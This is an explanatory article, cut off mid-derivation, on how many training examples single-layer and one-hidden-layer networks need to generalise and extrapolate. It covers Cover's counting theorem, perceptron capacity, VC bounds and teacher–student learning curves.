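# How much training data a single-layer network needs to generalise and to extrapolate

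## What is a single-layer network, and what counts as going beyond its samples?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. Each example pairs an input, usually a list of numbers, with a target output, called its label. The aim is usually generalisation, since a lookup table would be a simpler way to reproduce the labels. Sarle (2002), in *comp.ai.neural-nets FAQ, Part 3 of 7*, a reference document for an internet discussion group, describes generalisation as producing outputs close to the target values on inputs outside the training set. For large networks, most of what is known about how many examples this takes comes from experiments. Theorists can often calculate the number for the smallest networks, which have one layer of trained weights or one hidden layer.

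"Generalisation" covers two rather different tasks, as a small example shows. Suppose five inputs, picked at random between −1 and 1, are −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Their labels follow the rule y = 1 + 2x, so they are −0.6, 0.2, 1, 1.8 and 2.6. A straight line fits all five points exactly, and it predicts 2 at x = 0.5 and 21 at x = 10. Both predictions are right if the rule holds everywhere. But the five points alone give decent grounds for the prediction at x = 0.5 and hardly any for the one at x = 10, which is far outside the range the inputs were picked from.

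### The networks

The straight line is already a neural network, about the smallest there is. With d inputs instead of one it becomes the linear unit,

f(x) = w·x + b,

where w·x stands for the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … over all d inputs, and b, the bias, is a constant that training also adjusts. Bishop and Bishop (2024), in *Deep Learning*, present linear regression, the statistician's name for fitting this function, as a network with a single layer of learnable parameters.

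The perceptron computes the same sum and keeps only its sign:

f(x) = sign(w·x + b).

The network's output is +1 or −1, so it sorts inputs into two classes with a flat boundary between them (a point when d = 1, a straight line when d = 2). With w = 2 and b = 1, it gives +1 when x is above −0.5 and −1 when x is below. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, similarly define single-layer networks as those whose inputs connect directly to the outputs through one layer of weights, with each output unit passing its weighted sum through a nonlinear function that levels off.

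A one-hidden-layer network puts m intermediate units between input and output:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ) + c.

Each hidden unit computes its own weighted sum and applies a nonlinear function σ, the activation function, to it. Common choices are tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, and the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Without σ, the two rounds of weighted sums would collapse into one and the network would be a linear unit again. Training has (d + 2)m + 1 numbers to set. Papers that drop the biases, such as *Disentangle Sample Size and Initialization Effect on Perfect Generalization for Single-Neuron Target* (2024), have (d + 1)m. Even a small network can approximate quite different functions. In Christopher Bishop's textbook chapter *Neural Networks* (2006), a network with three tanh units, ten adjustable numbers in all, is trained on 50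 points between −1 and 1 and can approximate x², sin x, |x| or a step function, depending on which one supplied the labels.

Authors use "single-layer" for all of these, and they count layers inconsistently. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung count layers of weights in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, so they write of "single-layer perceptrons". Duda, Hart and Stork, in the textbook chapter *Multilayer Neural Networks*, count layers of units, including the inputs, so the same perceptron has two layers. Bishop recommends "two-layer" for the network with one hidden layer, which other authors call three-layer or single-hidden-layer. A reader of a theorem about "two-layer networks" therefore has to check which kind the author means. Sarle, in another part of the FAQ, called the counting of layers "a matter of considerable dispute" and sensibly advised people to state the number of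 hidden layers. "Shallow network" is a convenient name for the whole family.

### Fixed features and trained features

Whether a network counts as single-layer depends more on which weights training changes than on how many layers of units it has. Frank Rosenblatt's original 1958 perceptron had three layers of units but only one set of adjustable weights.

The outputs of the hidden units are features of the input, and training may keep these features fixed. In a random-features model, the hidden weights are set randomly at the start and never change. Training picks only the coefficients a₁ to aₘ and the constant c, which is the same problem as fitting a linear unit whose inputs are the m features. Kernel regression, a closely related method, predicts the output at x as a weighted sum of similarities K(x, xᵢ) between x and each training input xᵢ. The similarity function K is chosen before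 training, and choosing it amounts to choosing fixed features, possibly infinitely many of them. In the example, the fixed features 1 and x can produce only straight lines, while 1, x, x², …, x⁵ can produce a curve with several turns.

The alternative is to train the hidden weights too, so that a tanh unit can move its bend to wherever the data curve. *Neural Networks* notes that the training error is then no longer a convex function of the weights, shaped like a single bowl, and training can get stuck in a local minimum. Even when the hidden weights are trained, the hidden features stay essentially where they started under some conditions, which theorists call the kernel regime. They call it feature learning when the hidden units turn towards the directions in input space that matter for the task.

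### Distributions, errors and the sample ratio

Calculations about learning usually assume that each training input is drawn independently from the same probability distribution, called the training distribution. Its support is the set of inputs it can produce. In the example, the distribution is uniform between −1 and 1, so its support is that interval. For photographs or medical records, nobody can write the distribution down, and where its support ends is partly a matter of judgement.

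The generalisation error is the expected error on a fresh input from the training distribution. For a numerical output, the error is usually the squared difference between prediction and truth. For a classifier, the generalisation error is the probability of a wrong label. Practitioners estimate the generalisation error on a held-out test set. Sarle says that for the estimate to be unbiased, the test set must represent the cases of interest and must not be used to choose between networks.

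The extrapolation error is the expected error on inputs outside the support. Hay and Sharon (2026), in *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees*, distinguish the squared error over the domain that supplies the samples from the squared error over a separate extrapolation domain. The definition must also specify where outside the support the inputs lie, because predicting at x = 1.1 is very different from predicting at x = 10. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, draw training inputs uniformly between −1 and 1 in every coordinate and require accuracy under any test distribution on a larger box, including distributions that never produce an input from the training range.

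Now suppose that a little noise in the five labels changes the fitted line from 1 + 2x to 1 + 2.1x. The prediction is off by 0.05 at x = 0.5 and by 1 at x = 10. The generalisation error, measured here as the squared difference from the true rule averaged over the interval from −1 to 1, is about 0.0033. Averaged over inputs between 9 and 11, the squared error is about 1.003, roughly 300 times as large. This is a favourable example, because the true rule is a straight line and only the fitted slope is slightly wrong.

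The sample complexity of a learning problem is the number of examples, n, needed to reduce the error to a stated level. Whether n is large or small depends on the number of inputs, d. Five points are plenty for fitting a line, but with a thousand inputs, infinitely many weight settings of a linear unit fit five points perfectly. Much of the theory therefore uses the sample ratio, α = n/d, which is 5 for the line and 0.005 for the unit with a thousand inputs. Baum and Lyuu use α in this sense in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, but their n is the number of inputs. For a perceptron, α is also the number of examples per weight, ignoring the bias. A network with m hidden units has roughly m times as many weights, so at the same α it has far fewer examples per weight.

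### Three ways of going beyond the samples

The input x = 0.5 is new only in that it was not among the five training inputs. The training distribution could have produced it, and two of the five lie close by on either side. Errors on inputs like this make up most of the generalisation error.

The training distribution could also have produced x = 0.9, so this input counts towards the generalisation error like any other, but it lies outside the range of the five training points. Some researchers would call a prediction there an extrapolation. *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* (2019) notes that people often use the word but rarely define it, and applies it whenever at least one feature of the input is larger or smaller than any value it took in training. Others draw the line at the convex hull of the sample, the smallest convex region that contains it. Both boundaries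 depend on the particular sample, so adding a sixth point at 0.95 would put x = 0.9 inside them.

Drawing more samples from the training distribution cannot cover x = 10, because that point is outside the distribution's support. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) defines extrapolation as prediction for an input that the source distribution does not cover, and this is the sense meant in "extrapolation error".

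Conversely, an input can lie among the sampled points but outside the support of the training distribution. If the distribution produced inputs only between −1 and −0.5 and between 0.5 and 1, x = 0 would be such an input. Sarle warned about such cases, noting that inputs inside large "holes" in the training data may effectively require extrapolation.

Distribution shift means any difference between the distribution in training and the distribution in use, even if no input falls outside the training support. For example, if all later inputs fell between 0.9 and 1, the distribution would have shifted without leaving the support. "Interpolation" is the opposite of extrapolation, but it is also a common name for reproducing every training label, including the noise. "Exact fit" is the clearer term for this second meaning.

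### Why some assumption is always necessary

The straight line is far from the only function that passes through the five points. Add to it the term

c · x(x² − 0.16)(x² − 0.64),

which is zero at all five inputs whatever the value of c. Every choice of c gives a different function with a perfect record on the data. With c = 1 the prediction at x = 0.5 barely moves, from 2 to 1.98, and at x = 0.9 it goes from 2.8 to 2.9. At x = 10 it goes from 21 to about 99,222. It would be a mistake to conclude that x = 0.5 is safe by nature, however. With c = 1,000 the prediction there is −15.55, and the five points have no more to do with ruling that out than with ruling out the 99,222.

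*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) counts the functions that fit a learner's observations in a finite setting. If there are N possible inputs and k possible labels, and the learner has observed the labels of n different inputs, then k^(N − n) functions fit the observations. With ten inputs, two labels and six observations, sixteen functions remain. At each of the four unseen inputs, eight of them give one label and eight give the other. So a learner that starts by treating all functions as equally likely learns nothing about those four inputs from the six observations.

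Knowing that a function is smooth is not enough for a learner to determine it from a finite number of measurements. *Discovering Physical Representation Languages* (2026) points out that some small region always remains unmeasured, and that adding a smooth bump there changes the function without changing any measured value. Choosing each measurement based on earlier results does not help, because the results are the same with and without the bump.

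A learner can generalise beyond its samples because of its inductive bias, an assumption that favours some functions over others before the data arrive. *Advances in Machine Learning* (2025) describes this bias as a restriction, based on prior information about the task, on the set of functions the learner may choose from. Its example of a learner without any useful restriction is a classifier that returns the stored label for every input it has seen and one fixed label for all the rest. This classifier has zero training error, but its predictions on new inputs are useless. If the restriction is too severe, the learner does badly on both the training data and new data.

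A linear unit can represent only straight lines or, with more inputs, flat surfaces. The restriction is harder to identify in a network with one hidden layer. With enough hidden units, such a network can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as one likes, so the architecture alone excludes very little. The restriction must then come from something else, such as a limit on the size of the weights or a tendency of the training procedure to arrive at some exact fits and not others.

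An assumption that is strong enough near the data may be much too weak far away. Suppose we know only the five exact labels in the example and that the rule's slope always stays between −3 and 3. The label at x = 0.4 is 1.8, so the value at 0.5 can be at most 2.1. The label at x = 0.8 is 2.6, so the value at 0.5 must be at least 1.7. At x = 10, the nearest training input is 9.2 away, and the value could be anywhere between −25 and 30.2. Hay and Sharon call extrapolation "fundamentally under-determined" from noisy samples alone, and their method adds information about the extrapolation region by using functions known to lie within a certified distance of the truth there. A network's output doesn't show that such information is missing. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) observes that a network still gives an answer outside its training range.

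## How many examples rule out a fit by chance?

The five points in the earlier example lay exactly on a line, which has only two adjustable numbers, so luck is a poor explanation for that fit. A perceptron has an easier task, because it only has to put each example on the correct side of a boundary. With few examples, it can often do this even if a coin toss decided each label. An exact fit is therefore evidence of a rule only if coin-toss labels would rarely allow one. Cover (1964) calculated exactly how often such labels allow an exact fit in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*.

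### Counting the labellings a perceptron can fit

A perceptron with d inputs and no bias has a boundary that passes through the origin. There are 2ⁿ ways to label n points with +1 and −1, and C(n, d) is the number of these that the perceptron can reproduce. The points must be in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. Points drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy this with probability one.

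The derivation adds the points one at a time. Suppose the perceptron can fit some labelling of the first n points, and a new point x arrives. At least one label for x is always possible, since any boundary that fits the old labels puts x on one side or the other. Both labels are possible exactly when some boundary that fits the old labels runs through x itself, because a tiny tilt then moves x to either side. A boundary through x has one degree of freedom fewer than a free one, so the number of old labellings it can fit is the count for d − 1 inputs. This gives

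C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1).

A single point can have either label, so C(1, d) = 2. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, applies the recursion repeatedly from that starting value and arrives at

C(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)],

where (n−1 choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n − 1.

With d = 3, the perceptron can fit all 8 labellings of three points. For four points, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 out of 16. The two it cannot fit are easy to find for the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). If the first three have the label +1, all three weights must be positive, so the fourth point cannot have the label −1. Reversing all four labels gives the other impossible case. For six points, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 5 + 10) = 32 out of 64, exactly half.

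For every d, a perceptron has a probability of one half of fitting coin-toss labels when n = 2d. The probability for any n is C(n, d)/2ⁿ, which equals the probability of getting fewer than d heads in n − 1 tosses. When n = 2d, there are 2d − 1 tosses, so either heads or tails must come up at most d − 1 times, but not both, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Cover also imagined adding randomly labelled points until the perceptron fails. It can fit 2d points on average, which confirmed a colleague's conjecture, based on experiments. Cover therefore proposed two random patterns per weight as the perceptron's natural capacity.

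As the number of examples grows, a large perceptron goes abruptly from almost certainly fitting coin-toss labels to almost certainly failing to. With d = 100, the chance of a fit is about 93% for 180 examples, 9% for 220 and less than 0.1% for 250. With d = 3 the change is much more gradual, and the chance is still 23% for eight examples.

A bias counts as one more weight, so a perceptron with a bias reaches the halfway point at 2(d + 1) examples, as Reed and Marks note. The shape of the boundary doesn't affect the count if the classifier is linear in its adjustable coefficients and the points are in general position in its feature space. For example, a quadratic boundary in two inputs uses the six features 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂², so it can fit half of all labellings of 12 points. Similarly, a random-features classifier with m fixed features can fit about 2m random labels, however few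 inputs it has.

### What an exact fit is evidence of

If a perceptron with three weights fits six examples exactly, the fit is almost worthless as evidence of a rule, because the perceptron could fit random labels half of the time. Xu, Ohzeki and Kabashima (2025), in *Storage capacity of perceptron with variable selection*, treat the question as a statistical test in which random labels are the null hypothesis. By the usual 5% standard, a perceptron with three weights needs 12 examples, since the probability of a chance fit is still 5.5% at 11. One with a hundred weights needs about 225. Ruling out chance for a large perceptron therefore takes only slightly more than two examples per weight.

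This holds only if the researchers chose the inputs before looking at the labels. Suppose a study takes 20 measurements from each of 12 patients and reports that three of the measurements separate the sick from the healthy perfectly. A perceptron with three weights has a 3.3% chance of fitting 12 coin-toss labels. But there are 1,140 ways to choose three measurements out of 20, so on average about 37 of those sets would separate the two groups even if the diagnoses were coin tosses.

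Xu and colleagues calculate the size of this effect for a perceptron that may use only a fraction ρ of its N inputs, when N is large. With randomly chosen inputs, the perceptron can fit up to about 2ρN random labels, as Cover's count implies. Beyond that number, typical choices of inputs fail, but exponentially many exceptional choices still work, up to a higher limit. Their value for this limit is approximate because the calculation assumes a symmetry that breaks down in this range. Finding the best choice is computationally infeasible for large N, but the effect does not depend on finding it. A greedy algorithm that adds one input at a time also fitted random labels beyond 2ρN when they ran it on 64, 128 and 256 inputs, with a thousand trials for each size.

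Even when a fit by chance is ruled out, the data may not determine the label of the next point. Cover called a new point ambiguous if two perceptrons that both fit the training labels disagree about it. The derivation above gives the number of such cases, because a new point is ambiguous exactly when a boundary that fits the training labels can pass through it. If all the labellings that the perceptron can fit are equally likely, the probability that the new point is ambiguous is C(n, d−1) / C(n, d). For d = 3, the probabilities are as follows.

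| Examples | Labellings the perceptron can fit | Chance of fitting coin-toss labels | Chance that the next label is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 of 8 | 100% | 75% |
| 4 | 14 of 16 | 87.5% | 57% |
| 6 | 32 of 64 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 8 | 58 of 256 | 23% | 28% |
| 12 | 134 of 4,096 | 3.3% | 18% |
| 20 | 382 of 1,048,576 | 0.04% | 10% |

The last column falls much more slowly than the one before it. For large d, nearly every new point is ambiguous until the sample ratio α = n/d reaches 2, and after that the chance of ambiguity approaches 1/(α − 1). This chance is a half at three examples per weight and falls to a tenth only at eleven. It is not the error rate, because a guess about an ambiguous point may well be right. Cover also left out that real classes tend to form clusters and that many training procedures place the boundary midway between the classes, both of which help in practice. If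 a definite rule supplies the labels, theorists can calculate the error itself, and for some rules it drops to exactly zero at a finite sample ratio.

### Capacity when the weights are restricted

The physicist Elizabeth Gardner obtained the same capacity of 2 in 1987 and 1988 by measuring volumes instead of counting labellings. All weight vectors of a given length form the surface of a sphere, and each random example removes the half of the surface whose vectors mislabel it. Gardner calculated the fraction of the surface that typically remains after n examples and found that it vanishes at α = 2. She used the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and Shcherbina and Tirozzi later proved the result in *Rigorous Solution of the Gardner Problem*. Her approach also handles cases that Cover's argument cannot, such as correlated patterns and weights restricted to certain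 values.

Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, applied the method to a perceptron whose weights can only be +1 or −1. The capacity of this perceptron is at most 1. Its d weights have 2ᵈ possible settings, and each setting fits n coin-toss labels with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The expected number of settings that fit is therefore 2^(d−n), which is tiny once n is noticeably larger than d. Krauth and Mézard found that the true capacity is lower, about 0.83. A hundred such weights can fit about 83 random labels, compared with about 200 for real-valued weights.

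They also gave a rough geometric explanation of the number. The 2ᵈ allowed settings are the corners of a cube inscribed in Gardner's sphere. The surviving region should contain at least one corner as long as it covers more than a fraction 2⁻ᵈ of the sphere's surface, which holds up to α ≈ 0.85 by Gardner's formula. This estimate is too high because it relies on an average, which can be misleading here. Huang (2024) explains in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* that rare data sets with a great many solutions dominate the expected number of working settings, so the typical number is exponentially smaller.

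Proving the value of 0.83 took until 2026. Ding and Sun proved in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018) that the capacity is at least that large, and Huang proved that it is no larger, but both proofs assumed inequalities about explicit functions that nobody had rigorously verified. Altschuler and Tikhomirov's *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron* (2024) needed no such assumption but gave a looser upper bound of 0.847. Shmalo then verified the missing inequalities in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (2026) by interval arithmetic, in which a computer works with ranges guaranteed to contain the true values. This completed the proof and placed the capacity between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600.

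Below capacity, a fitting set of weights exists, but an algorithm may still fail to find it. For real weights, Mézard noted in *The space of interactions in neural networks* (1989) that the solutions form a convex region and that good algorithms can reach capacity. For ±1 weights, by contrast, Gong and Li proved in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (2026) that almost every solution is isolated, meaning that changing any group of its weights, up to a fixed fraction of the total, mislabels at least one example. This holds at every positive ratio of examples to weights, however small. An algorithm that changes a few weights at a time therefore cannot move from one typical solution to another without mislabelling examples on the way.

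### From capacity to a guarantee

The capacity determines when an exact fit would be surprising, but it does not bound the generalisation error. The easiest case to bound is a single classifier chosen before seeing any data. If its generalisation error is more than ε, the probability that it fits all n independent examples is below (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1 and n = 100, this is about 0.00003, so fitting all 100 examples practically rules out an error above 10%.

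This argument fails for a trained classifier, because training picks the classifier after seeing the data and may pick one that fits by luck. The bound therefore has to cover every candidate at once. If there are M candidates, the probability that any with an error above ε fits all n examples is less than M(1 − ε)ⁿ. A perceptron with 100 inputs and weights of ±1 has 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, but 702 examples, about seven per weight, bring the bound below 1% for ε = 0.1. Uniform convergence means that, as the sample grows, the training error approaches the generalisation error for every classifier in the class simultaneously.

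With real-valued weights, M is infinite, so the argument needs a different way of counting. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis treated two classifiers as the same if they agree on the n training points and on n imagined fresh points, which stand in for the test data. For a perceptron, Cover's formula then gives C(2n, d) different cases instead of infinitely many.

The number of ways a class of classifiers can label n points depends on its VC dimension v, the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. For a perceptron without a bias, v is d, because at least two labellings of any d + 1 points are impossible. The perceptron's capacity, the number of random labels it can typically fit, is larger, at 2d, because it requires only a typical labelling to be possible, not every one. When n is larger than v, the number of labellings is at most (en/v)ᵛ, where e ≈ 2.718.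 This bound grows only as a power of n, while the chance that a bad classifier fits all n examples shrinks exponentially. With enough data, the exponential decrease outweighs the growth in labellings, but a larger v means that more data is needed.

Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, extended this reasoning to networks of threshold units, each of which outputs the sign of its weighted sum. Let N be the number of hidden and output units and W the number of weights, biases included. Going through the units one by one and multiplying the numbers of labellings that each can produce, they found at most (eNn/W)ᵂ labellings for the whole network. The VC dimension is then at most 2W log₂(eN). Suppose training uses at least

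n = (32W/ε) ln(32N/ε)

examples and the network labels at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of them correctly. Then, with a confidence of at least 1 − 8e^(−1.5W), its generalisation error is no more than ε. The order of this bound is (W/ε) log(N/ε). It applies to any training algorithm, and the labels may even be partly random.

They also derived a lower bound for networks with d inputs and one hidden layer of m threshold units. When m is even, the VC dimension of such a network is at least md, which is nearly the number of weights if the network is large. If ε is at most 1/8, then for any algorithm that uses fewer than (md − 1)/(32ε) examples, there is a distribution of examples that the network could fit perfectly but on which the algorithm has at least a 1% chance of ending with an error above ε. This lower bound is of order W/ε, so it is smaller than the upper bound by a logarithmic factor and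 a large constant factor.

The number of examples needed depends heavily on the constant. A network with 100 inputs and 20 hidden units has 102 × 20 + 1 = 2,041 weights and 21 units. For an error of 10%, the upper bound is about 5.8 million examples, and the lower bound rules out only samples smaller than 625. The ratio W/ε is 20,410, and it would double for an error of 5%. Baum and Haussler called their constants crude and suspected that the true ones are closer to 1. For 10% error, their guess agrees with the engineer Bernard Widrow's rule of thumb of ten training examples per weight, which in their view works fairly well in practice. About 20,000 examples is therefore a sensible number to plan for, but no theorem guarantees that it is enough.

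Their analysis also covers training procedures that set most weights to zero. The bound then depends mainly on the number of remaining weights and only logarithmically on the total number of connections. Choosing the best-looking inputs after seeing the labels, which produced 37 lucky fits in the example of the 12 patients, therefore requires only moderately more examples.

All of these guarantees hold for any distribution, which is why textbooks often call them "distribution-free", but the test examples must come from the same distribution as the training examples. The proof compares the n training examples with an imagined fresh sample of n more. If all 2n points come from one source, each was as likely to land in the training half as in the fresh half, so a classifier could do well on one half and badly on the other only if the split were improbable. This argument doesn't hold if the fresh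 points come from another source. A network trained on 5.8 million examples could mislabel every input outside the support of the training distribution without violating the theorem.

### How the bounds compare with experiments

In *Scaling and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Ahmad and Tesauro measured how many examples a simple network needs. Their 1988 experiments used the majority function, which outputs 1 if more than half of its binary inputs are on. A perceptron can represent this function exactly, so any errors come from a lack of data or from the training. Their network had no hidden units, and its output was a smooth version of the perceptron's step. They trained it from random weights by gradient descent on random patterns, tested it on other random patterns and averaged the results of several runs.

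With 25 inputs, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of training examples. Based on the measured slope, it halved with about every 70 additional examples. When networks were trained on 3d, 5d or 7d examples, where d is the number of inputs, the failure rate for each multiple stayed roughly constant as d varied. The number of examples needed for a given accuracy therefore grows in proportion to d. This agrees with the theoretical lower and upper bounds for larger networks, which also grow about linearly with the number of weights.

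The three estimates of the number of examples needed are very different. If the failure rate starts at 50%, as with pure guessing, the slope for 25 inputs implies that about 160 examples reduce it to 10%. The network has 26 weights, so the W/ε rule gives 260. A version of the VC bound for classifiers that fit their training examples exactly, which Turmon and Fine quote in *Sample Size Requirements For Feedforward Neural Networks*, gives about 7,200.

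Such a bound doesn't account for how the inputs are coded or which examples are chosen, and both affected generalisation in the experiments. Writing the inputs as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1 improved generalisation by about 5 to 10% for the same number of examples, even though the recoding doesn't change which labellings the network can produce and so leaves the VC dimension the same. The choice of examples had a larger effect. When Ahmad and Tesauro trained only on "border" patterns, in which the number of active inputs is just above or just below half, the failures fell faster than exponentially. In their data, 3d border patterns were always enough to classify the whole test set correctly. The fraction of random patterns that are border patterns shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, so Ahmad and Tesauro estimated that perfect learning from random patterns takes on the order of d^(3/2) examples.

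The border patterns also show how a change in distribution can raise the error rate, even when the new inputs stay within the support of the original distribution. With 25 inputs, about 31% of random patterns are border patterns. If a network fails on 10% of random patterns and all its mistakes are on border patterns, it would fail on about 32% of inputs in an application that consisted entirely of close votes.

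Turmon and Fine investigated why the bounds are so high. They began with the classical VC bound on the probability that the largest gap between training error and generalisation error, over all networks in a class, exceeds a given size. The bound is uninformative unless it is below 1, which for a VC dimension of 50 and a gap of 0.1 takes about 68,000 examples. Practitioners successfully train networks of this size with orders of magnitude fewer.

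The figure of 68,000 is higher than necessary partly because it covers every network in the class, including those that are wrong half of the time. Measuring an error rate near one half to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² examples, while measuring one near zero takes only on the order of 1/ε. If we consider only networks that fit the training examples exactly, the requirement drops to about 13,900.

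The rest comes from the worst-case counting. The bound has to hold for every distribution, including the hardest one. It also adds up the failure probabilities of all the labellings as if each could fail separately. But two networks with similar weights make nearly the same mistakes, so if one looks better on the training data than it really is, the other probably does too. Adding their probabilities therefore counts nearly the same failure many times.

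Turmon and Fine replaced this sum with an estimate that counts networks that fail together as one failure. They treated the gap between training and generalisation error as a random function of the weights, in which networks with too large a gap form clumps. The probability that at least one clump exists is roughly the probability that a single network fails, multiplied by the number of typical clumps that would fill the weight space. The size of a clump depends on how strongly the errors of neighbouring networks are correlated, which can be estimated from the training data. For a perceptron that fits its training data exactly, with inputs spread uniformly over a cube, their simulations gave a requirement of about 5.4W/ε examples. For 50 weights and 10% error that is 2,700, a fifth of the VC figure but more than five times the W/ε rule.

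This improvement relies on the clump calculation, which is a heuristic whose constant comes from simulations with one particular input distribution. The factor of 5.4 would have to be estimated again for any other distribution, whereas the VC bound would still hold. Neither figure explains why networks with more weights than training examples can predict well, in some cases even after fitting noisy labels exactly.

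## How fast does error fall on typical data, and when does it jump to zero?

The VC bounds are high partly because they hold for every distribution and every rule. To calculate what happens on typical data, physicists choose a particular distribution and rule. They draw the inputs at random and label them with a perceptron with fixed weights, called the teacher. A second perceptron, the student, then learns from the n labelled examples. Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida pioneered this teacher–student model in 1989. Because the teacher's weights are known, physicists can often calculate the student's generalisation error exactly. When d is large, the error depends on the sample ratio α = n/d, the training method and the values that the weights may take.

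### The error as an angle

Let w* be the teacher's weights and w the student's, both without a bias. Their overlap R is the cosine of the angle θ between them:

R = w·w* / (|w| |w*|).

Suppose that the inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, as they are when every coordinate is an independent normal variable. Only the part of an input that lies in the plane of w and w* affects the two labels, and this part is also equally likely to point in any direction. Within the plane, each perceptron's boundary is a line through the origin, and the two lines cross at the angle θ. The perceptrons disagree in two opposite wedges of width θ, which take up 2θ of the full circle of 2π. The generalisation error is therefore

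ε = θ/π = arccos(R)/π.

Kinzel (1997) derives the formula from the same picture in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*. When d is large, the formula also holds approximately for inputs whose coordinates are random signs.

A high overlap can still mean a considerable error. At R = 0.9 the student mislabels 14% of inputs, and an error of 1% requires an overlap of 0.9995. If all d weights are +1 or −1 and the student has k of them wrong, then R = 1 − 2k/d. With 100 weights, a single wrong one gives R = 0.98 and an error of 6.4%. For small k, the error grows as the square root of the fraction of wrong weights, so the first few wrong weights add the most error, which is why the error jumps to zero.

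### Real-valued weights: a smooth decline

When the weights can be any real numbers, many students fit the same training data. A simple benchmark is a student picked at random from those that fit. The best possible prediction, called Bayes-optimal, is the majority vote of all the students that fit. For large α, *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) gives the Bayes-optimal error as 0.4417/α. The random student's error is about 0.625/α, √2 times as large.

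The factor follows from the geometry. Let q be the typical overlap between two random students that fit the data. If the teacher's weights were drawn at random, nothing in the data distinguishes the teacher from these students, so a random student's overlap with the teacher is also q. The average of many such students' weight vectors, each scaled to length 1, has length √q and a dot product of q with the teacher, so its overlap with the teacher is q/√q = √q. When q is close to 1, √q is about half as far from 1 as q is, so the averaged student's angle to the teacher is smaller by a factor of √2. For a perceptron with many inputs, this averaged student predicts as well as the majority vote. The technical report *Calculation of the Learning Curve of Bayes Optimal Classification Algorithm* (1991) found that the ratio also approaches √2 when the training examples are noisy.

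A rough argument explains the 1/α. A new example is informative only if the students that still fit disagree about its label, and the chance of this is proportional to the typical angle θ between them. An informative example removes a sizeable fraction of the remaining students. These students fill a region whose volume scales roughly as θᵈ, so removing half of them reduces θ by a fraction of only about 1/d. Over d examples, θ therefore shrinks by a fraction proportional to θ. This means dθ/dα = −cθ² for some constant c, which gives θ = 1/(cα) for large α. Learning slows because informative examples become rare. There are always students at smaller angles from the teacher, so the error never reaches zero at a finite α.

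To reach 10% error, the random student needs about six examples per weight and the Bayes-optimal student about four. With 50 weights, that is roughly 300 and 200 examples, compared with the 2,700 that Turmon and Fine estimated and the 500 given by the W/ε rule. The slope that Ahmad and Tesauro measured for the majority function also implied about six examples per weight at this error. However, their failure rate fell exponentially, so their curve agrees with the random student's only in this region.

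Ordinary training methods can come close to the optimum. Aubin and colleagues proved a formula for the error of students that minimise a convex loss with a penalty on large weights, and checked it against simulations with 1,000 inputs. The maximum-margin student, whose boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples, has an error of about 0.500/α. Logistic regression, which fits a smooth version of the step, came within about 0.00001 of the Bayes-optimal error with a tuned penalty. The error of ridge regression, which fits the labels as if they were numerical outputs, falls only as 0.2405/√α. At 100 examples per weight it is 2.4%, compared with 0.5% for the maximum-margin student.

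Aubin and colleagues also compared these results with general bounds. Uniform convergence over all weight settings guarantees only a decline proportional to 1/√α, and they cite a physics calculation in which some weight settings do have a gap that large between training and generalisation error. A margin-based bound did even worse, growing with α because the margin shrinks quickly as more examples fall near the boundary. The comparison slightly undersells VC theory, since its bound for classifiers that fit their training data exactly falls almost as fast as 1/α. But none of these bounds predicts the constant, which determines whether a project needs six examples per weight or sixty.

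### Weights of ±1: a sudden jump

Around 1990, several groups of physicists found that if the teacher and student perceptrons can only have weights of +1 or −1, the error declines at first and then drops to exactly zero at a finite ratio of examples to weights, α. Géza Györgyi put the jump at α ≈ 1.245 in 1990. With 1,000 weights, this means that about 1,245 examples leave only one student that fits, the one with the teacher's weights. Also in 1990, Sompolinsky and colleagues found that discrete weights can produce such a jump, while the error of networks with smoothly varying weights falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples.

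These results came from the replica method, so they were not yet theorems. Baum and Lyuu were the first to prove that the transition exists, but they could only show that it happens by α = 2.0821. Their numerical results suggested perfect generalisation down to about 1.5. A year later, *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (Lyuu and Rivin, 1992) lowered the proven bound to 1.448.

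Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved that the replica formula for the optimal error is correct in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*. They locate the jump at 1.249. Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2025) give 1.245 for the same threshold in *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron*. The values come from evaluating the formula numerically, and Barbier and colleagues did not rigorously bound the numerical error.

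### Counting the wrong students

The bound of 1.448 takes only three steps to derive. First, count the students at each overlap. A student with overlap R has a fraction (1 − R)/2 of its weights wrong. The number of ways to choose the wrong ones is roughly e^(d·S(R)), where S(R) is the entropy per weight:

S(R) = ln 2 − ½[(1 + R) ln(1 + R) + (1 − R) ln(1 − R)].

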